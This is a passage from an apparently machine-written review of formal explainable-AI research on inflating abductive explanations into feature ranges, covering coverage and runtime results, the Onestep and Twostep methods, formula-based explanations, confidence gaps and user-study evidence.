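| iris | 4 | 9.65% | 9.85% | 8.1 | 0.6 |

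Searching for the widest explanation at least doubled average coverage on six of the 12 data sets. On others, such as iris and car, ordinary inflation already gave close to the maximum coverage. On four data sets, the widest explanation for at least one instance covered more than 3,000 times as much as the ordinary one. The widest explanations were not much longer than the ordinary ones, and on wine-recog they were far shorter, averaging 4.3 features instead of 11.2.

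The search took about 33 seconds per instance, averaged over the data sets, while finding an ordinary iAXp took about a quarter of a second. The integer-programming solver finished within the time limit on all 300 instances. A MaxSAT solver, which extends SAT solving to optimization, ran out of time on 34 of them with the better of two encodings and on 68 with the other.

The experiment uses a single ordinary iAXp per instance as its baseline. Each takes a quarter of a second, so one could compute more than a hundred in 33 seconds, using different feature orders and starting AXps, and keep the widest. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain this method would achieve. The method wouldn't prove that its result was the widest possible, but many users could do without that proof, since every iAXp gives the same guarantee about the prediction.

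The results for boosted trees were similar. Average coverage at least doubled on five of the 12 data sets, and rose most on ann-thyroid, from 1.34% to 17.77%. It barely changed on car, from 26.54% to 26.91%, which was also the highest average for any data set. The paper's text gives coverage of up to 53% for boosted trees, but its table doesn't support this, and the figure matches the random forest result for car. The search took about 12 seconds on average. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, also give an encoding for random forests whose trees cast weighted votes, so the same search can explain those too.

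## How wide the ranges get and what they tell a user

In their 2024 experiment, Izza and colleagues inflated explanations for random forests. They used one forest of 100 trees for each of 35 data sets, and the forests' average accuracy was 88%. They computed and inflated one AXp for each of up to 200 randomly chosen instances per data set. Inflation took an average of 7.72 seconds on a laptop with a dual-core processor and 8 GB of memory. The table shows the averages for seven data sets, and its last column gives the factor by which inflation increased coverage.

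| Data set | Features | Features in AXp | Seconds for AXp | Seconds for inflation | Coverage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 5.6 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 2 × 10² |
| iris | 4 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 9 × 10² |
| wine-recog | 13 | 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| magic | 10 | 6.3 | 0.25 | 6.84 | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| texture | 40 | 22.8 | 1.06 | 13.19 | 5 × 10³⁸ |
| vowel | 13 | 7.7 | 1.28 | 28.05 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
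| wpbc | 33 | 19.9 | 0.80 | 144.48 | 1 × 10²⁷ |

Inflating an AXp took about five times as long as finding it on the median data set, and more than ten times as long on 11 of the 34 data sets in the paper's table. The abstract's phrase "not that much greater cost" is fair for adult, a data set about incomes, where inflation took about twice as long as finding the AXp. But for wpbc, which is about the return of breast cancer, inflation took 144 seconds on average, 180 times as long as finding the AXp.

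Inflation usually adds little time in absolute terms, taking less than a second on 18 of those data sets. A loan officer explaining one decision would hardly notice the difference, but an auditor explaining thousands might. Izza and colleagues attribute the slow cases to the trees' thresholds dividing the features into many intervals. That can't be the whole reason, because explanations for magic gained about four times as many intervals as those for wpbc, in a twentieth of the time. The individual sufficiency checks were probably harder on wpbc.

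Inflated CXps were cheaper. They took less than a second on all but two data sets and never more than 2.25 seconds on average.

### What a 10⁴⁰-fold gain means

The paper's text gives the largest gain in coverage as 10⁴⁰-fold, while the highest average in its table is 5 × 10³⁸, for texture. Neither figure shows how widely an explanation applies. The calculation multiplies together the numbers of intervals the explanation allows for each of its features, and an AXp allows only one interval per feature. If inflation raises this to 48 intervals for each of 23 features, the gain is 48²³, or about 5 × 10³⁸. A long explanation can therefore have a very large gain because it restricts many features, even though each extra restriction makes it apply to fewer inputs.

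The original AXp also allows only a tiny share of the possible combinations of intervals. If each of those 23 features had 200 intervals, the AXp would allow about one combination in 10⁵³. An explanation 5 × 10³⁸ times as wide would still allow only about one in 10¹⁴.

The gain for wine-recog is more than 20,000 times the gain for iris. But the group's 2025 experiment measured coverage directly on newly trained forests, and there ordinary inflated explanations covered about six times as much of the input space for iris as for wine-recog.

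### Leaving room for later features

The 2024 algorithm widens ranges in fixed steps, which are slow if small and can overshoot the true limit if large. Rocha Filho and colleagues designed Onestep to avoid these steps by finding each end of a range with one optimization. But Onestep still widens each feature's range as far as it can before turning to the next, which can leave no room to widen later ones. Their second method, Twostep, goes through the features twice. In the first round it finds each range as Onestep does, but keeps only a fraction p of the distance from the instance's value to each end, so later features only have to be compatible with these shortened ranges. In the second round it widens every range again as far as the guarantee allows.

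For the student with marks of 8 in the quiz, exam and homework and no project, widening the exam range fully first leaves the quiz at exactly 8. Twostep with p = 0.5 first widens the exam range only half as far in each direction, to between 7.83 and 8.67, so the quiz range can widen too. After the second round, the exam mark can be anywhere from 7.75 to just under 9, and the quiz mark anywhere from 7.83 to just under 8.67.

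Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 data sets. For each, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by a straight boundary, and a neural network with one hidden layer. They trained on a quarter of the data and explained the predictions for the rest. They mainly measured how many data points fall within all the ranges of an explanation. The instance being explained always does, so the minimum is one. The table gives the averages for eight of the data sets, with p = 0.25 for Twostep.

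| Data set | Points | Features | SVM, Onestep | SVM, Twostep | Network, Onestep | Network, Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood transfusion | 748 | 4 | 519.92 | 520.85 | 149.55 | 157.78 |
| Banknote | 1,372 | 4 | 36.03 | 49.60 | 25.15 | 33.34 |
| User knowledge | 403 | 5 | 38.29 | 37.81 | 12.85 | 13.91 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 12.07 | 15.52 | 7.42 | 8.90 |
| Glass | 214 | 9 | 24.66 | 26.19 | 1.46 | 2.52 |
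| Climate | 540 | 18 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in coverage of up to 72.60%, comes from the neural network for glass, where the average explanation covered 2.52 data points instead of 1.46, or about one more piece of glass. The gain for banknotes is smaller in percentage terms but more useful, at 8 to 14 extra data points per explanation. On the user knowledge data, Twostep covered slightly fewer points than Onestep with the SVM, by at most 1.38%. Twostep is also slower, though the average time per explanation never exceeded about five seconds.

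Rocha Filho and colleagues ran Onestep instead of the 2024 algorithm, arguing that Onestep is faster and does not overshoot. The substitution is reasonable for measuring coverage, since the original with a very small step would produce almost the same ranges. But they didn't time the original, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster Onestep is.

### Explanations that cover one data point

The last three rows of the table matter more than the difference between the two methods. On the climate, breast cancer and ionosphere data, the average explanation covered almost no instances other than the one it came from. For the SVM on the breast cancer data, a Onestep explanation covered an average of 0.04 patients out of the other 568, or about one in 14,000.

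Coverage can be low even when each range is wide, because a data point has to fall within every range at once, and coverage shrinks with each feature in the explanation. Suppose an explanation has 15 features and each range contains 60% of the patients. If the features were independent, only about 0.05% of patients would fall within all 15 ranges, which is fewer than one patient in a group of 569.

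Izza and colleagues also tested coverage on artificial data points, which they made by slightly changing each value of the instance. For most data sets, they changed values by up to a tenth of the feature's domain. For breast cancer and ionosphere, they reduced this to a thousandth, because with larger changes both methods might have covered none of the points. They acknowledge as a limitation that both methods lose coverage in data with many features.

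For such data, inflation doesn't let people relate one explanation to several cases, as Izza and colleagues had hoped it would. It may still help the person whose case it explains, by showing how much each value could change.

### What a range adds and what it leaves out

An example from the diabetes data shows both. The SVM predicts diabetes for a patient with a glucose value of 194 and a body mass index (BMI) of 35.9. Onestep produces the rule

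if glucose is between 188.96 and 199 and BMI is between 35.66 and 67.10, then the prediction is positive.

The ranges show that the classifier's decision would stay the same if the glucose value were five points lower or the BMI were higher, but might change if the BMI were slightly lower.

But for the same patient, Twostep produces a rule with glucose from 190.56 and BMI from 34.45, with the same upper limits. Both rules are correct, though a reader of the first might conclude that a BMI of 35 puts the prediction in doubt, while the second guarantees the prediction at that BMI if glucose is high enough. Because the model is linear, the lower corners of the two rules lie on the same straight boundary, along which one point of BMI makes up for about 1.3 points of glucose, a trade-off that separate ranges cannot express.

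Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, address this problem with formulas that can combine several features. Their method has a solver prove that the instance's values force the prediction. It then extracts from the proof a more general formula that still guarantees the prediction, a technique called Craig interpolation. For the student with three marks of 8, one valid formula of this kind is

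7 ≤ 0.3Q + 0.6X < 8 and R < 9.

This shows directly that a better exam mark can make up for a worse quiz mark. It covers eight times as many combinations of the two marks as the Twostep ranges above.

Labbaf and colleagues compared formulas with ranges on a small neural network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features. Computing a formula took 0.04 seconds and one solver call on average, while computing the ranges took 0.53 seconds and 40 calls. But the formulas were longer, with an average of 51 inequalities compared with nine for the ranges. Simplifying the formulas as far as possible cut them to about six inequalities but took around eight seconds, and each remaining inequality can still involve several features.

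In the pairwise comparisons, neither kind of explanation contained the other. The 2024 code works only for trees, so Labbaf and colleagues wrote their own version for neural networks. They strictly limited how often it could try to widen a range, which may have made its ranges narrower than necessary. They call their explanations more meaningful, but report that some formulas were too complicated to read.

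Ranges also include combinations of values that no real person has. The rule for the diabetes patient holds for any age and any number of pregnancies, so it covers a 21-year-old with 15 pregnancies. This makes the guarantee stronger than anyone needs, and it can make the ranges narrower. A single impossible patient with a different prediction can stop a range from growing, even if every real patient in the wider range would get the same prediction. Izza and colleagues cite methods that exclude impossible combinations, but they don't use them in their own experiment.

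The explanations also omit the model's confidence. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, computed the lowest confidence that a boosted-tree model can have in its prediction for any input that an AXp covers. On a data set of emails, the model's confidence in one of the two classes averaged 92% for the explained instances, but the AXps guaranteed an average of only 52%. Raising the guaranteed confidence to 89% required about 19 features per explanation instead of 13.

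Inflation can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged, because an inflated explanation covers everything its AXp covers and usually more. The algorithm also stops widening a range only when the class could change, so the range may include inputs for which the model's confidence is barely above 50%. Chagas and colleagues leave confidence guarantees for inflated explanations to future work. Without one, a reader could easily take the guarantee that the predicted class won't change as a sign that the model is confident in it.

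### Evidence from users

Neither the 2024 paper nor its 2025 successor tested with users whether ranges help people understand a model better or make better decisions, which is a separate question from how much information the ranges contain. The available evidence comes from related kinds of explanation.

"Even if" explanations, also called semi-factuals, are the closest to inflated explanations. An example is "even if you asked for double the loan, you would still be accepted". They usually give the largest change to one feature that leaves the outcome the same, much like giving one end of a range. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) describes an even closer link, since some researchers define semi-factuals as the smallest set of features that guarantees the outcome, which is the shortest AXp.

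In user studies reported in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026), people preferred semi-factuals that also name a feature that makes the large change possible. One example is an applicant who could borrow $65,000 instead of $20,000 because his credit score is good enough. An inflated explanation would list the credit score if the decision depended on it, but it wouldn't show that the score matters more as the loan grows. Aryal and Keane found such a shift in importance in 89% of about 10,000 good semi-factuals. The user studies support naming the trade-off as well as the limit, though preferring an explanation doesn't show that people understand the model better.

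Anchors rules look even more like inflated explanations, but studies of these rules have had conflicting results. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes two such studies. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed Anchors, found that its rules helped people predict a model's output more accurately than LIME did. Hase and Bansal found the opposite for tabular data, which is the kind of data that inflated explanations have mostly been used on. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that the rules came without any reasoning. Users could make the same complaint about an inflated explanation, because it gives the limits of a range but doesn't explain why they lie there.

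According to the review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), rule-based explanations often made users rely more on a model's predictions, even when these were wrong. A proof could make this worse, because it only guarantees what the model will predict, and a wrong prediction can still have a valid inflated explanation. The review also cites a study with 100 participants in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. This is a concern for data sets such as texture, where an explanation has 23 features on average and each may come with several intervals.

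Higher trust in a classifier would be weak evidence that ranges inform its users. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of biased models on 818 non-experts, using five tools including Anchors. People who understood a model better noticed more bias and trusted the model less. Stating how strongly each feature affected the prediction improved understanding. Inflated explanations don't give this information, so users couldn't answer the study's comprehension question about which feature has the most predictive power from a list of ranges.

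*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a more suitable measure of an explanation's value, which is how much it improves the accuracy of people's decisions. To apply this measure to inflated explanations, researchers could show exact values to one group and ranges to another, then ask both what the model would predict for new cases. They would have to choose the data carefully, because a set of ranges determines the model's prediction for about a dozen patients in the diabetes data, but participants given the breast cancer data would almost never see a new patient to whom the ranges apply.
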